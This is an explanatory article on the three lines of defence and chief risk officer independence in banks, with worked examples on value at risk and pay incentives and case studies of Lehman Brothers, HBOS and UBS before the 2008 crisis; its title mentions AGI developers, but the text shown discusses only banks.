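# Chief risk officer independence and the three lines of defence in banks, and what they would secure at an AGI developer

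## What are the three lines of defence, and what does a chief risk officer do?

The three lines of defence model divides responsibility for risk inside a firm. The first line is the business units, which take risks and are accountable for them. The second line is a risk and compliance function, separate from those units, that sets limits and questions what the units do. The third line is internal audit, which tests whether the first two are doing their jobs. The chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive who runs the risk function.

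The three lines of defence model developed in finance, and most large banks now use some form of it. It is also relevant to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, because in these companies, as in banks, the people who gain from a risky decision don't bear all of the harm if it goes wrong.

### Why a bank may take too much risk

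Banks run mostly on borrowed money. A bank with $100 of assets might get $95 from depositors and other lenders and $5 from shareholders. Its assets are then 20 times its shareholders' money, a ratio called leverage, so a 5% fall in the assets wipes the shareholders out. Limited liability means they lose nothing beyond that $5, and any further loss falls on the lenders.

Suppose this bank can bet on a coin flip that gains $10 on heads and loses $12 on tails. The bet loses $1 on average, so nobody who bore the whole outcome would take it. But the shareholders gain $10 on heads and lose only $5 on tails, an average gain of $2.50, so they should want the bank to take it. The lenders gain nothing on heads and lose $7 on tails, an average loss of $3.50.

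Lenders who saw this coming would charge more or take their money out. Deposit insurance, a guarantee that depositors get their money back if the bank fails, removes much of that pressure, because insured depositors have little reason to care what the bank does. The insurer bears the loss instead, and in a big enough failure taxpayers do too. The UK Parliament's *Report on banking regulation and supervision* (2009) called it intolerable for banks to exploit the government's implicit guarantee of deposits to make risky bets on their own account. The problem can also arise without exotic trading. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority, described HBOS as "at root a simple bank", yet the bank's collapse in October 2008 still required a major contribution of public money.

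The coin flip overstates the temptation for a healthy bank, whose owners would also lose years of future profit if it failed. It fits a bank close to failure much better.

Bank staff also have lopsided incentives. A trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit shares in the gains, but at worst loses the bonus and the job. *Whose Line Is It Anyway* (Daisley, McGuire and colleagues, 2015), a note from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, says banks have a second line because risk takers have these incentives, think short-term and tend to be optimists.

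Staff may take more risk than the owners want, and the owners may want more risk than the public does. The three lines directly address only the first problem. All three sit inside the firm, under a board that the shareholders elect. Turner (2022), in *Three lines of defence*, describes the model as an internal framework for preventing breaches of the firm's own risk appetite. If the board sets a reckless appetite, the three lines can work perfectly and still allow the firm to take reckless risks.

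### Who does what

The standard short statement of the roles is *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), a position paper from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' international professional body. It distinguishes between people who own and manage a risk, people who oversee it, and people who provide independent assurance, meaning an evidence-based opinion on whether the controls work.

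Balbir Bakhshi, a risk executive at Deutsche Bank, explained in Risk.net's *The three lines of defence* that most employees of a bank with a big trading business are in the first line, which includes traders and salespeople, their managers, and the IT and operations staff who support them. These employees also run the everyday controls and have to fix any flaws found in them.

The second line usually includes risk management, compliance (which watches for breaches of law and regulation) and financial control. Its staff build the system for measuring risk, monitor exposures and challenge the first line. Challenge here means that someone with the standing to change a decision asks informed questions about it. Risk managers need to understand a trade to challenge it effectively, but senior risk managers admitted to Risk.net that their teams sometimes had too few people who had ever worked on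 a risk-taking desk.

The CRO looks at risk across the whole bank, and so can notice when five business units have all made the same bet on house prices. The head of a trading desk or a loan officer wouldn't notice, because each sees only their own desk or loans. In a typical large bank, the CRO proposes how much risk the bank should accept, divides that amount among the businesses, decides whether a business may exceed its share, and reports to the board on the bank's current risks.

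Internal audit makes no risk decisions. Its staff take their tasks from the board or its audit committee and report back there, as *The three lines of defence* (2015), by the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), explains. Risk managers may redesign a control themselves, which makes them part of management, so the IIA argues that they "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board and that only auditors can. However, the IIA represents auditors, and bank regulators expect more independence from a risk function than this. Zhivitskaya (2015), in *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews and fieldwork in London financial firms, raised the possibility that the audit and risk professions had promoted the model partly to define a role for themselves.

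The three lines serve the board of directors and senior management, which are not lines themselves. A large bank's board typically delegates the detailed work to two committees of directors. The risk committee oversees how much risk the bank takes and hears from the second line, while the audit committee oversees the accounts and controls and hears from internal audit. The external auditors and the supervisor are outside the bank. The supervisor is the public authority that examines the bank and can order it to change.

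Real organisation charts are less tidy than the model. Zhivitskaya compared diagrams of the model from the four biggest accounting firms. All four put risk management in the second line and internal audit in the third, but PwC put human resources in the first line while KPMG put it in the second. KPMG also put external auditors in the third line.

### From risk appetite to a number on a desk

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that the board has said in advance the firm will accept. A board might decide that the bank must be able to get through a severe recession without losing more than a fifth of its capital. Traders can't act on a statement like that, so the risk function turns it into limits, which are numerical ceilings on what each desk or business may have at stake. The British bank Close Brothers describes the same process in its *Risk Management Framework*, where the group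 sets risk appetites and then monitors them with defined metrics and limits.

A common metric for trading desks is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days. A desk with a one-day 99% VaR of $20 million has a 1% chance of losing more than $20 million the next day, so it should exceed that loss on about two or three trading days a year. One way to estimate VaR is to calculate what today's positions would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days, then find the loss that only the five worst days exceeded.

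VaR doesn't measure how large the loss will be on the one day in a hundred when losses exceed it. A bank with a VaR of $20 million could lose $25 million on that day, or $500 million. An estimate based on recent history also comes out low after a couple of calm years, even if markets are about to become volatile.

### A trade that breaks the limit

Suppose a trading desk has a one-day 99% VaR limit of $20 million, and its positions use $18 million of it. A trader wants to add a trade whose VaR, taken alone, is $16 million. The combined VaR will usually be less than the $34 million sum, because the trade and the existing positions won't usually have their bad days together. If returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, and the trade is uncorrelated with the rest of the desk, the combined VaR is √(18² + 16²), or about $24 million, which is $4 million over the limit.

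Much of the work on this decision happened months earlier. The board approved the bank's risk appetite on the risk committee's advice. The CRO's staff used it to set a limit for all trading and gave this desk its $20 million limit. The desk head accepted that limit and must keep the desk within it. Risk staff, rather than traders, tested and approved the VaR model. At some point, internal audit checked that every position on the desk is included in the model, because a trade missing from the data doesn't count towards the limit.

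When the trader enters the proposed trade, the system shows a combined VaR of $24 million, and the trader may not go ahead. The desk head can drop the trade, shrink it, hedge it or ask for a higher limit. If the desk head asks for a higher limit, a market risk manager on the CRO's staff checks the estimate. The manager questions the assumption of zero correlation, because if the true correlation is 0.5, the combined VaR is more like $29 million, and correlations that look low in quiet markets often jump in a panic. The manager also asks how many days it would take to sell the position and what the desk would lose in a repeat of 2008.

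The risk manager can refuse the request, grant a temporary increase with an end date, or send the request upwards. Banks write down in advance who may approve how much. A small excess might need only the risk manager's signature, and a larger one might need the CRO's. Anything that would break a limit set by the board goes to the risk committee. The risk manager turns down the full trade but points out that half of it would bring the desk to √(18² + 8²), about $19.7 million, so the desk trades half. Internal audit takes no part in the decision, because auditors who helped approve the trade would later have to judge their own approval.

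(A desk head who hears "no" can still go over the risk manager's head to the chief executive and point to the desk's profits. Whether the refusal survives depends on the CRO's independence: roughly, who can fire the CRO, who sets the CRO's pay, and whether the CRO can reach the board directly.)

Afterwards the desk is responsible for the position and any losses on it. The desk head has to keep monitoring it, because VaR can rise above the limit without any new trades if markets become more volatile. Each evening the risk function recalculates the desk's VaR from records that the traders don't control, and reports any breach. It also counts the days on which the desk lost more than its VaR. The model predicts two or three such days a year. Ten would suggest that the model underestimates the risk, and that a limit of $20 million has been letting the desk risk considerably more than that.

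Months later, the auditors pull a sample of limit requests from across the bank. They check whether each person who signed had the authority to do so, and whether the temporary increases ended. If someone renewed an increase every month for a year, the desk in practice never had a limit of $20 million. The findings go to the audit committee. If something has gone badly wrong in the meantime, the auditors also do the post-mortem. Under the British auditors' code that Risk.net describes, it must cover internal audit's own part in the failure.

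### Where the model and the job came from

Financial firms were using the three lines of defence, under that name, by 2003, ten years before the IIA's paper and well before the crisis. That year the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, reported that "a number of firms had adopted a 'three lines of defence' approach", and named the lines as business managers, risk functions and internal audit. Zhivitskaya and Turner both quote the passage. The FSA apparently hadn't required firms to adopt the model. Some consultants have claimed that it did, but Zhivitskaya could find no document to confirm this. Trade publications often date the model too late. Potter and Toburen (2016), in *The 3 Lines of Defense for Good Risk Management*, called it "a new governance model", and Risk.net credits the 2011 principles on operational risk from the Basel Committee, the international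 body of bank supervisors.

It is unclear how much further back the model goes. Kutler (2019), in *Comments Invited on Three Lines of Defense Update*, puts its introduction in the 1990s, and the accounting firm Deloitte says the late 1990s and early 2000s. Those dates fit a 1999 paper, cited by Zhivitskaya, in which the Basel Committee asked banks for four kinds of oversight: by the board, by people outside the daily running of the business, by direct supervisors in each business area, and by independent risk and audit functions. That list contains most of the model's parts, though not its name, and it puts risk and audit in a single item. Guesses about where the phrase came from range from the military to sport, and Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call the model's origins opaque. The model also spread unevenly. The chair of one large institution's risk committee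 told Zhivitskaya of working in banking for twelve or thirteen years before hearing much about it, in 2007 or 2008.

In 2013 the IIA set the model out in a form that a firm in any industry could copy, and it revised the model in 2020. Even the diagram in the 2013 paper was adapted from earlier guidance by European associations of auditors and risk managers.

The CRO's job has a clearer beginning, at least by James Lam's own account in Insurance Business' *A risk manager's rise to the C-suite and the boardroom*. In the early 1990s Lam joined GE Capital Markets Services, part of General Electric's finance arm, and needed a title for his business cards. He proposed "chief risk officer" by analogy with "chief information officer", which was becoming a familiar title for the executive who brought a company's separate technologies together. He later became the first CRO of the investment firm Fidelity,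 where he chaired a risk committee and oversaw 40 businesses. According to Stanford Law School's profile *James Lam*, his job at GE covered business strategy, finance and operations as well as risk management and oversight of trading. A bank supervisor today would probably object to that combination, since a CRO who helps to set the strategy then has to challenge it.

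## What makes a risk officer independent?

A CRO is independent to the extent that the people who take risks, and the executives who profit from them, can't punish the risk function, starve it, hide things from it or go around it. Most of this depends on seven arrangements: whom the CRO reports to, who hires and fires the CRO, how the bank sets the CRO's pay, who controls the risk function's budget and staff, whether the function gets its data directly, whether it can take a dispute to the board, and whether it can veto a decision. (Post-2008 rules impose several of these on large banks.)

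Pay is the easiest of the seven to put numbers on.

### Pay, and a losing bet that everyone wants to approve

Suppose a position has a 95% chance of gaining $10 million and a 5% chance of losing $300 million. Its expected value is 0.95 × $10 million − 0.05 × $300 million, or minus $5.5 million, so the bank should refuse it. The trader gets 10% of any gain and pays nothing towards a loss. The trader's expected bonus is 0.95 × $1 million, or $0.95 million, so the trader wants the position.

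The bet needs a risk officer's approval. If the officer's bonus is 1% of the same gains, approving the bet is worth 0.95 × $100,000, or $95,000, in expectation, and refusing is worth nothing. Even an officer who knows that the bet loses money on average therefore has a financial incentive to find assumptions that make it look fine.

Traders around the world held positions like this before the crisis. *Financial Risk Management*, by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, describes them writing insurance against rare events, for instance by selling protection against default. The seller collects a premium in most years and pays out heavily in a few. Normally, according to the paper, risk management makes sure that the bank doesn't count the whole premium as income. In the example, the premium is $10 million and there is a 5% chance of a $310 million payout, so the expected payout is $15.5 million. If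 the bank had to set that much aside, the desk would show a loss of $5.5 million from the start, and the trader would have no gain to take 10% of. But someone has to estimate the 5%, and that person's bonus shouldn't depend on the estimate.

Fixed pay removes the $95,000. The officer's pay then gives no reason to approve or refuse the bet, so the decision depends mostly on the officer's career. Suppose the bank would fire the officer if the bet failed, and losing the job would cost the officer $2 million in future earnings. Approving then has an expected cost of 5% × $2 million, or $100,000. If refusing a popular trade carries a 10% chance that the chief executive forces the officer out, refusing has an expected cost of $200,000, and the officer still approves. So fixed pay may achieve little if the chief executive alone controls dismissal.

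Deferral means that the bank holds bonuses back for several years and cancels them if losses turn up. Suppose a loss would wipe out $4 million of the trader's deferred bonuses. The bet now offers a 95% chance of another $1 million and a 5% chance of losing the $4 million. It is worth $0.75 million on average (0.95 − 0.20), so the trader still wants it. With a deferred pot of P million dollars, the trader wants the bet as long as 0.05 × P is less than 0.95, so the pot would have to reach $19 million to remove the incentive. At $1 million a year, that would take 19 years.

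Clawback lets the bank recover bonuses already paid to the trader. This puts more of the trader's money at risk, but the threshold is still $19 million, and the trader may have spent the money or may fight for it in court. Deferral and clawback work better on a risk officer who has no share in the desk's gains. If a loss would cancel $500,000 of the officer's deferred pay, approving the bet costs the officer an expected $25,000 and earns nothing, so even a modest amount of deferred pay gives the officer a reason to refuse.

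An officer who takes blame for losses and gets no credit for gains also has an incentive to refuse good bets. If the chance of loss were 1% instead of 5%, the same position would be worth $6.9 million to the bank, but the officer would still rather say no.

### Why the objector looks wrong for years

If the bank takes the original position once a year, the chance of getting through five years without a loss is 0.95⁵, or 77%. By then the desk has made $50 million, and the officer who objected every year appears to have been wrong five times in a row. The chance of getting through ten years without a loss is 60%. A single loss equals thirty years of gains.

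Five good years should count only slightly against the officer. Suppose the desk puts the annual chance of a loss at 1% and the officer puts it at 5%. The position breaks even at about 3.2%, so it is worth holding only if the desk is right. The chance of five years without a loss is 95% if the desk is right and 77% if the officer is. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now give the desk about a 55% chance. But banks set bonuses and promotions every year, and I'd guess few of the people who set them do this calculation.

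A loss does not prove that a decision was bad, since even a bet with a 1% chance of loss will sometimes lose. *Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2022) distinguishes flawed assessments by risk managers from decisions that were reasonable at the time but lost money. To judge a CRO fairly, directors need to hear the CRO's arguments directly and have a record of what the CRO argued at the time.

### Who the CRO answers to

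If the CRO reported to the head of trading, the head of trading would write the CRO's appraisal. Reporting to the chief financial officer avoids that, but the chief financial officer has earnings targets to meet. Reporting to the chief executive gets the CRO into the meetings where executives make decisions and gives business heads a reason to respond to the CRO, but it offers little protection when the risky strategy is the chief executive's own.

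Reporting directly to the board stops the chief executive from filtering the CRO's bad news. But directors are part-time and rely on management for most of what they know, so they can't back the CRO up in daily arguments. The usual compromise is for the CRO to report to both the board and the chief executive, ideally with some board meetings that the chief executive doesn't attend.

RMA, a professional association for risk managers in finance, surveyed 135 institutions (RMA 2020). The CRO reported to the chief executive at 57% of them, to the board at 15% and to the chief financial officer at 5%. The other 23% gave answers such as the chief operating officer, the legal department or a board committee. Among institutions with at least $250 billion in assets, 75% named the chief executive. The percentages for the full sample add up to 100%, so they don't show how many CROs report to both the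 chief executive and the board.

Bank Director (2026), which publishes research for US bank boards, found that 54% of respondents' banks had a CRO. Of those respondents, 81% said the CRO reported directly to the chief executive, and almost two-thirds said the CRO dealt with directors at every board meeting. The two surveys covered different banks, so the higher share reporting to chief executives isn't evidence of a trend. Whether a bank has a CRO depends largely on its size. Stewart (2026), in *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer?*, reports that 61% of banks with $1 billion to $5 billion in assets had one, compared with 96% of those with $5 billion to $10 billion.

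Neither reporting line does much to protect the CRO's independence if the chief executive can fire the CRO without the board's approval. When the board has to approve a dismissal, the chief executive must explain it to directors, who can also ask the CRO for an account. Requiring approval doesn't stop a chief executive from making the job so unpleasant that the CRO resigns.

Control over hiring matters before control over firing does, because a chief executive who picks a compliant CRO will never need to fire one. Stewart Goldman of the recruitment firm Korn Ferry suggested to Stewart that banks hiring their first CRO include the heads of business lines in the interviews to help the new function settle in. This would probably work, but it would also let those heads influence the choice of the person who will check them.

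### Budget, staff and data

An executive who can't overrule the CRO may still be able to cut the CRO's staff. A market risk manager with ten limit requests a week has time to ask what happens if correlations jump in a panic, but one with forty will probably accept the trading desk's numbers. Giving the board the final say on the risk function's budget makes it harder for the business to get its way by cutting risk staff.

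Fewer banks now plan to add risk staff. EY/IIF's *Shifting priorities* (2026), a survey of 101 banks by the accounting firm EY and a global association of financial firms, found that 49% expected to add second-line staff over the next three years, down from 68% a year earlier. The share expecting cuts rose from 16% to 30%. In AlixPartners' *2026 European Chief Risk Officer Survey* (2026), only 20% of CROs planned to add staff that year, down from 40% the year before. *The 2026 ProSight CRO Outlook Survey* (Devlin and Knox, 2025) found that half of CROs at banks with under $50 billion in assets expected their risk budgets to grow by more than 5% a year, compared with a fifth at larger banks.

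Smaller teams aren't necessarily less independent. Some of the slowdown comes from automation, and 73% of the 40 CROs in Teneo's *UK Financial Services Chief Risk Officer Survey 2026* (2026) said that their function's size and capability met the firm's needs. A cut that follows an unwelcome objection is more worrying, but headcount surveys can't distinguish it from other cuts. According to McKinsey's *Global risk productivity survey*, supervisors have pressed the largest European banks to add risk staff, using their own benchmarks for staffing.

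Direct access to data stops a desk from choosing what the risk function sees. A risk officer who has to ask traders for a list of their positions depends on them to send it accurately and on time. Access can be poor even when nobody is hiding anything. In Risk.net's benchmarking research, summarised in *Enterprise risk*, heads of enterprise risk (the teams that look across all of a bank's risks) complained of disparate systems and gaps in reporting, which often resulted from decisions made elsewhere in the bank.

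### Escalation and veto

The right to escalate lets a risk officer take a dispute above the person who wants the trade, and lets the CRO take one to the board's risk committee. Without that right, the more senior person wins the dispute. But escalating annoys people whose cooperation the officer will need later, so the officer may let a borderline case go.

Automatic alerts take away some of that choice. According to *Enterprise risk*, 71% of banks automatically escalate breaches of risk appetite. Four in five banks reported at least one breach in the past year. Those that reported none had thinner risk appetite frameworks, so they may just have had fewer limits to breach.

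A risk officer with a veto can stop a trade, while one who can only escalate it leaves the decision to someone else, who may approve it. Santos (2026), in *For enterprise risk, influence runs deeper than any veto*, reported that formal veto rights were concentrated among the largest lenders, which used them only as a last resort. The number of vetoes doesn't show how well the power works. Vetoes could be rare because desks drop or shrink proposals that they expect to lose, or because using the veto is so politically damaging that risk teams hardly dare.

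Giving the CRO a veto over any trade can make business heads feel less responsible for their trades, even if the CRO never uses it, because they can treat every trade the CRO didn't block as one the CRO approved.

A veto also doesn't help with decisions that the CRO hears about too late. In Risk.net's 2026 study of 52 banks, 72% said that risk appetite and mitigation were fully embedded in business planning and investment choices, but only 50% said so for launches of new products or services. AlixPartners, a consultancy, found that 35% of European CROs had only ad hoc or limited involvement in strategic decisions on AI, digital assets and new products, and said that CROs should arguably have a codified veto there. It advises firms on such matters, but the gap it describes is real enough. Tom Jasper, chief operating officer of the US bank Choice Financial Group, told Stewart that the CRO should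 come in at the beginning of a decision, not rubber-stamp it at the end. By then the bank may have hired the team and told its customers, which makes a refusal far more disruptive.

### The trade-off between independence and information

A risk officer who is involved from the beginning works closely with the business, which puts their independence at risk. To see what's at stake in the example, suppose half of all proposals have a 5% chance of the $300 million loss and half have a 1% chance, and only someone who knows the desk well can tell which are which.

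| Risk officer | Decision | Average value per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, but can't tell the bets apart | Approves all | +$0.70 million |
| Can tell them apart, but sides with the desk | Approves all | +$0.70 million |
| Independent, and can tell them apart | Approves only the 1% bets | +$3.45 million |

An independent officer who lacks information is worth no more here than an informed officer who lacks independence. If bad bets made up more than about 56% of proposals, the average value of a proposal would turn negative, and the distant officer would refuse everything, including the good bets. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks* (2014) describes this danger: a bank that looks at risk separately from return can destroy value by turning down projects that are worth their risk.

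The risk function needs people who look at the whole bank as well as people near the desk. Stulz, in *Risk Management, Governance, Culture, and Risk Taking in Banks*, points out that even a good risk adds to the bank's total risk, by an amount that depends on what else the bank holds at the time.

Chief risk officers (CROs) at banks have recently been working more closely with the business. In EY/IIF's *Agility in volatility*, a survey of 115 banks in late 2024, half of CROs said they were putting more emphasis on partnering with the business, up from 35% a year before. One CRO in the following year's survey said that risk meetings used to be consumed by regulatory matters but were now strategic discussions, including about how to grow the business. Working more closely could help CROs challenge the business with better information, or it could lead them to challenge it less.

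Some evidence suggests that the two roles overlap in practice. When RMA asked whether the second line did first-line work, 44% of respondents said yes, citing examples such as testing controls and fixing gaps in them. This kind of work led the IIA to doubt risk managers' independence. In Teneo's survey, 60% of CROs described their second line as fully independent of the first. CROs have an incentive to describe their own functions that way, so the true share may well be lower.

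One partial solution is to seat risk managers beside the traders while the CRO controls their pay, promotion and dismissal. They then hear about trades early, and the desk head can't end their careers. They may still adopt the traders' views after a few years, which is a reason to rotate them between desks, although some of what they have learned would be lost.

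## Why were risk officers overruled or bypassed before the 2008 crisis?

Lehman Brothers, HBOS and UBS all had risk functions before the 2008 crisis, but still lost enormous sums on property loans or securities backed by them. At Lehman, senior executives overruled a chief risk officer who wanted tighter limits. At HBOS, the head of regulatory risk says the chief executive fired him after he raised concerns, and the bank disputed his account. At UBS, the risk staff's own measurements made the bank's most dangerous holdings look almost riskless, so nobody needed to overrule the staff. More independence might have helped at Lehman and HBOS, but would probably have done little at UBS.

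### Lehman Brothers

Lehman, an American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), the result of a court-ordered examination of why the bank failed, traced much of the trouble to a change of strategy in 2006. Lehman had mostly bought property loans to package and sell, which its staff called the moving business. Its executives now wanted to be in the storage business too, holding commercial property, loans to heavily indebted companies and private equity stakes for longer. From late 2006 to early 2008, Lehman's net assets grew by 48%, and by one measure its hard-to-sell assets rose from $87 billion to $175 billion.

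Lehman's main control on its risk-taking was a firm-wide risk appetite limit, based on how much the firm could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. Lehman raised the limit three times in about a year.

| When | Firm-wide limit | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| During 2006 | $2.3 billion | Before the increases |
| End of 2006 | $3.3 billion | The CRO had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion |
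| September 2007 | $3.5 billion | Lehman had already been over the old limit |
| January 2008 | $4.0 billion | Executives backdated the increase to 3 December, which cancelled any breaches since then |

Lehman calculated its risk limit from projected revenue, so an optimistic forecast produced a higher limit. For 2008, Lehman's executives used a forecast of $21 billion, which they described to the board as very aggressive. One outside analyst expected about $19.2 billion. The executives also changed other assumptions. Valukas's financial advisers calculated that the previous year's assumptions would have produced a limit of about $2.5 billion instead of $4 billion. Lehman's measured risk had peaked in October 2007 at roughly $4.3 billion, almost 22% over the limit of $3.5 billion at the time.

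Madelyn Antoncic, the CRO who had asked for the smaller increase, also wanted to keep a limit on the size of any single loan deal. That limit depended partly on Lehman's equity, which was smaller than its rivals', so enforcing it meant turning down or shrinking big deals that competitors could take. Alex Kirk, who ran the lending business, agreed with her. Richard Fuld, the chief executive, and Lehman's president and head of investment banking overruled them both. Lehman then committed about $10 billion more on 24 of its largest deals than the limit would have allowed. By the summer of 2007, some executives were worried about whether Lehman could fund its commitments. One of them, Ian Lowitt, said firms have such limits because "markets do seize up" (quoted in Valukas's 2010 testimony to Congress).

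The largest of the property deals was the purchase of Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 apartments. In May 2007 Lehman agreed to help buy it for about $22 billion. Lehman's share included $2.3 billion of bridge equity, a temporary ownership stake that it hoped to sell to other investors. Risk managers told Valukas that they had minimal input into the decision. The deal was certain to push Lehman over its firm-wide limit, but Lehman didn't count any of it towards the limit for almost three months.

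Lehman's own risk staff, not its traders, left the Archstone deal out of the figures measured against the firm's risk limit, because their first estimates of its risk varied and they thought the figures unreasonable. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, told the bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, that she "hit the roof" when she found out. The board didn't learn until 15 October 2007 that Lehman had been over its limit for more than four months. Meanwhile, Lehman and its partners had sold only $71 million of the deal's $4.6 billion of bridge equity.

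Lehman's stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis, had a similar gap. They left out commercial property and private equity, a practice that began when Lehman owned little of either. A draft internal audit report in February 2007 advised the firm to address the main risks in its portfolio, including illiquidity and concentration, but Lehman took no significant steps to include private equity until 2008. Nobody showed senior management the result of an experimental test that year, which put the possible loss at $9.4 billion, including $7.4 billion from holdings that the regular tests had excluded.

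The appendices to the examiner's report, *Volume 8 Appendices 8-22*, put Lehman's risk staff at roughly 450, and a presentation Lehman prepared for the rating agency Standard & Poor's described the risk division as independent of the trading areas. But in 2006 David Goldfarb, the executive whose title included risk, was also the global head of principal investing, the activity Lehman was expanding. When Lehman broke its firm-wide limit, a committee of the top executives, the chief financial officer and the CRO decided what to do. Antoncic could therefore take a dispute to the top of the firm, but the executives there had chosen the growth strategy.

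Before the bankruptcy, journalists reported that Lehman had removed Antoncic and Michael Gelband, the head of the fixed income division, in 2007 because they opposed the build-up of risky assets. In Gelband's case, there is also testimony to support this. Valukas found that Gelband lost the job partly for not growing the business aggressively enough, although Fuld gave a different account. Gelband's successor had no direct experience in fixed income and lived in London.

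Valukas concluded that Lehman's executives had regularly disregarded or overruled the firm's risk controls, but he found too little evidence to support a legal claim against them. Lehman's risk limits were tools for management's own use, and management could exceed them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Lehman's main supervisor, knew about the breaches. SEC staff told Valukas that they didn't second-guess Lehman's business decisions as long as the firm had escalated the breaches properly. At a later hearing reported by Courthouse News, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, called the programme for supervising Lehman "flawed in its design".

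### HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS from 2002 to 2005. In written evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee in 2009, he compared the job to being "a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker". According to StrategicRISK's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*, Moore claimed that he had told the board to slow down and had known that the bank was a serious risk to financial stability. In later evidence, reported in City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*, he described threatening behaviour towards risk and compliance staff. He also objected to a reporting line that passed bad news up through executives whose job was to deliver growth.

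Moore says that the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, fired him in November 2004, after Moore presented research to the bank's audit committee. In his memorandum to the Treasury Committee, reprinted in Kamakura's *A case study in risk management failure*, he complains that his replacement came from sales and had never worked as a risk manager.

HBOS disputed Moore's account, saying that an outside review by the accounting firm KPMG had cleared the bank. According to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, the review found that Moore was not removed for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions". KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so the review was less independent than it sounds. The journalist Ian Fraser reports that Moore and Crosby's former boardroom colleagues contradicted each other in evidence to the Treasury Committee. Moore rejects the explanation that his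 post had become redundant, since the regulator required banks to fill it. Crosby had become deputy chairman of that regulator, the FSA, and resigned after Moore's evidence became public, though his resignation doesn't settle why Moore lost his job.

There is better evidence that the risk function was weak, because it doesn't depend on Moore. According to Compliance Monitor, the FSA had known of weaknesses in risk management at HBOS since the end of 2002, and a review by PricewaterhouseCoopers confirmed them. In December 2004, the month after Moore says he was fired, the FSA found that group risk still lacked the influence it needed over the business. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, reached a similar view in 2013. It found that the risk function had low status compared with the operating divisions, and that successive heads of risk had little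 experience in the field and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. (The Commission later criticised the three lines model itself.)

Keeping Moore might not have saved HBOS. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013) gives the Commission's estimate that losses in three divisions, Corporate, International and Treasury, would have made the bank insolvent whatever happened to its funding. Much of Moore's evidence concerned mis-selling instead. Property Week describes his complaints about a "driven" sales culture that risked selling customers products they didn't understand or need. Moore was right that HBOS was growing too fast, but a warning about mis-selling wouldn't have led directors to the corporate loans, and he left more than three years before the collapse.

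### UBS

By April 2008, the Swiss bank UBS had written down its assets by $37.4 billion over nine months, more than any other bank at that point (AP, *UBS will write down $19 billion*, 2008). That month, UBS published a report to its shareholders on what had gone wrong. Risk.net's summary, *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, lists the causes as inattention, overconfidence and poor risk procedures.

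Much of the damage came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. A CDO pools many debts and divides the payments into slices. The bottom slice takes the first losses, and the "super-senior" slice at the top loses money only after losses have wiped out the slices below it. Rating agencies gave these top slices their best rating, AAA.

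UBS told its shareholders that the risk function had relied on that AAA rating when it calculated value at risk. The rating determined which price history went into the model, and AAA prices had moved very little. As a result, even unhedged positions added little to the bank's measured risk.

A very large position can have a small VaR if past prices have barely moved. Suppose the standard deviation of past daily price moves is 0.02%. If returns follow a normal distribution, a $10 billion holding has a one-day 99% VaR of 2.33 × 0.02% × $10 billion, or about $4.7 million. A desk with a $20 million limit could then hold about $43 billion of super-senior CDOs. If their price fell by 30%, the desk would lose almost $13 billion, even though it had stayed within its limit every day before the fall.

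UBS had hedged many of its super-senior positions, but it typically bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses in their value. Its analysts had concluded from past price movements that this was enough. On a $10 billion position, 3% protection covers the first $300 million of losses. A 30% fall would cost $3 billion, leaving the bank to bear $2.7 billion.

UBS launched an in-house fund manager, Dillon Read Capital Management, in June 2006, and within six months people inside the bank were raising issues about its performance. UBS shut the business in 2007 but kept its mortgage positions. BBC News' *UBS admits errors to shareholders* (2008) reported the bank's admission that ambitious plans to grow revenue had contributed to its losses. But a risk officer who trusted the bank's figures had little reason to object to super-senior CDOs.

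### Firms that cut their exposure earlier

Some of UBS's competitors had identified the main sources of risk by the middle of 2006, which gave them as much as a year to sell or hedge while doing so was still affordable. The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of seven supervisory agencies from five countries, reported this in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). The agencies had sent a questionnaire to eleven big banks and securities firms in 2007 and interviewed their senior managers that November.

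The Group found four practices that distinguished these firms from the ones with larger losses:

- Their chief executives, CROs and business heads shared information with each other and made a plan for the whole firm, instead of leaving each business to decide for itself.
- They valued complex securities themselves and were sceptical of credit ratings. Once markets became turbulent, they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out what it would fetch.
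- They charged each business for the cash that the firm might have to find in a crisis, so a desk couldn't treat that risk as free.
- They used several measures of risk and could change the assumptions quickly. Some looked at the plain dollar size of their positions, which in the example above would have shown $43 billion.

Firms that did worse tended to keep super-senior CDOs on their books at or close to face value even as the underlying mortgages deteriorated. Some, like UBS, assumed these much newer securities would have as little volatility as AAA corporate debt. The Group was struck that firms relied on the agencies' ratings for CDOs and did not apply the sophisticated credit analysis they used in other businesses.

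None of the four practices is a reporting line or a rule about who can fire the CRO. This fits the earlier point that an independent officer is of limited use without good information. But independence may still have mattered, because a chief executive is more likely to have a frank discussion with a CRO who has some standing.

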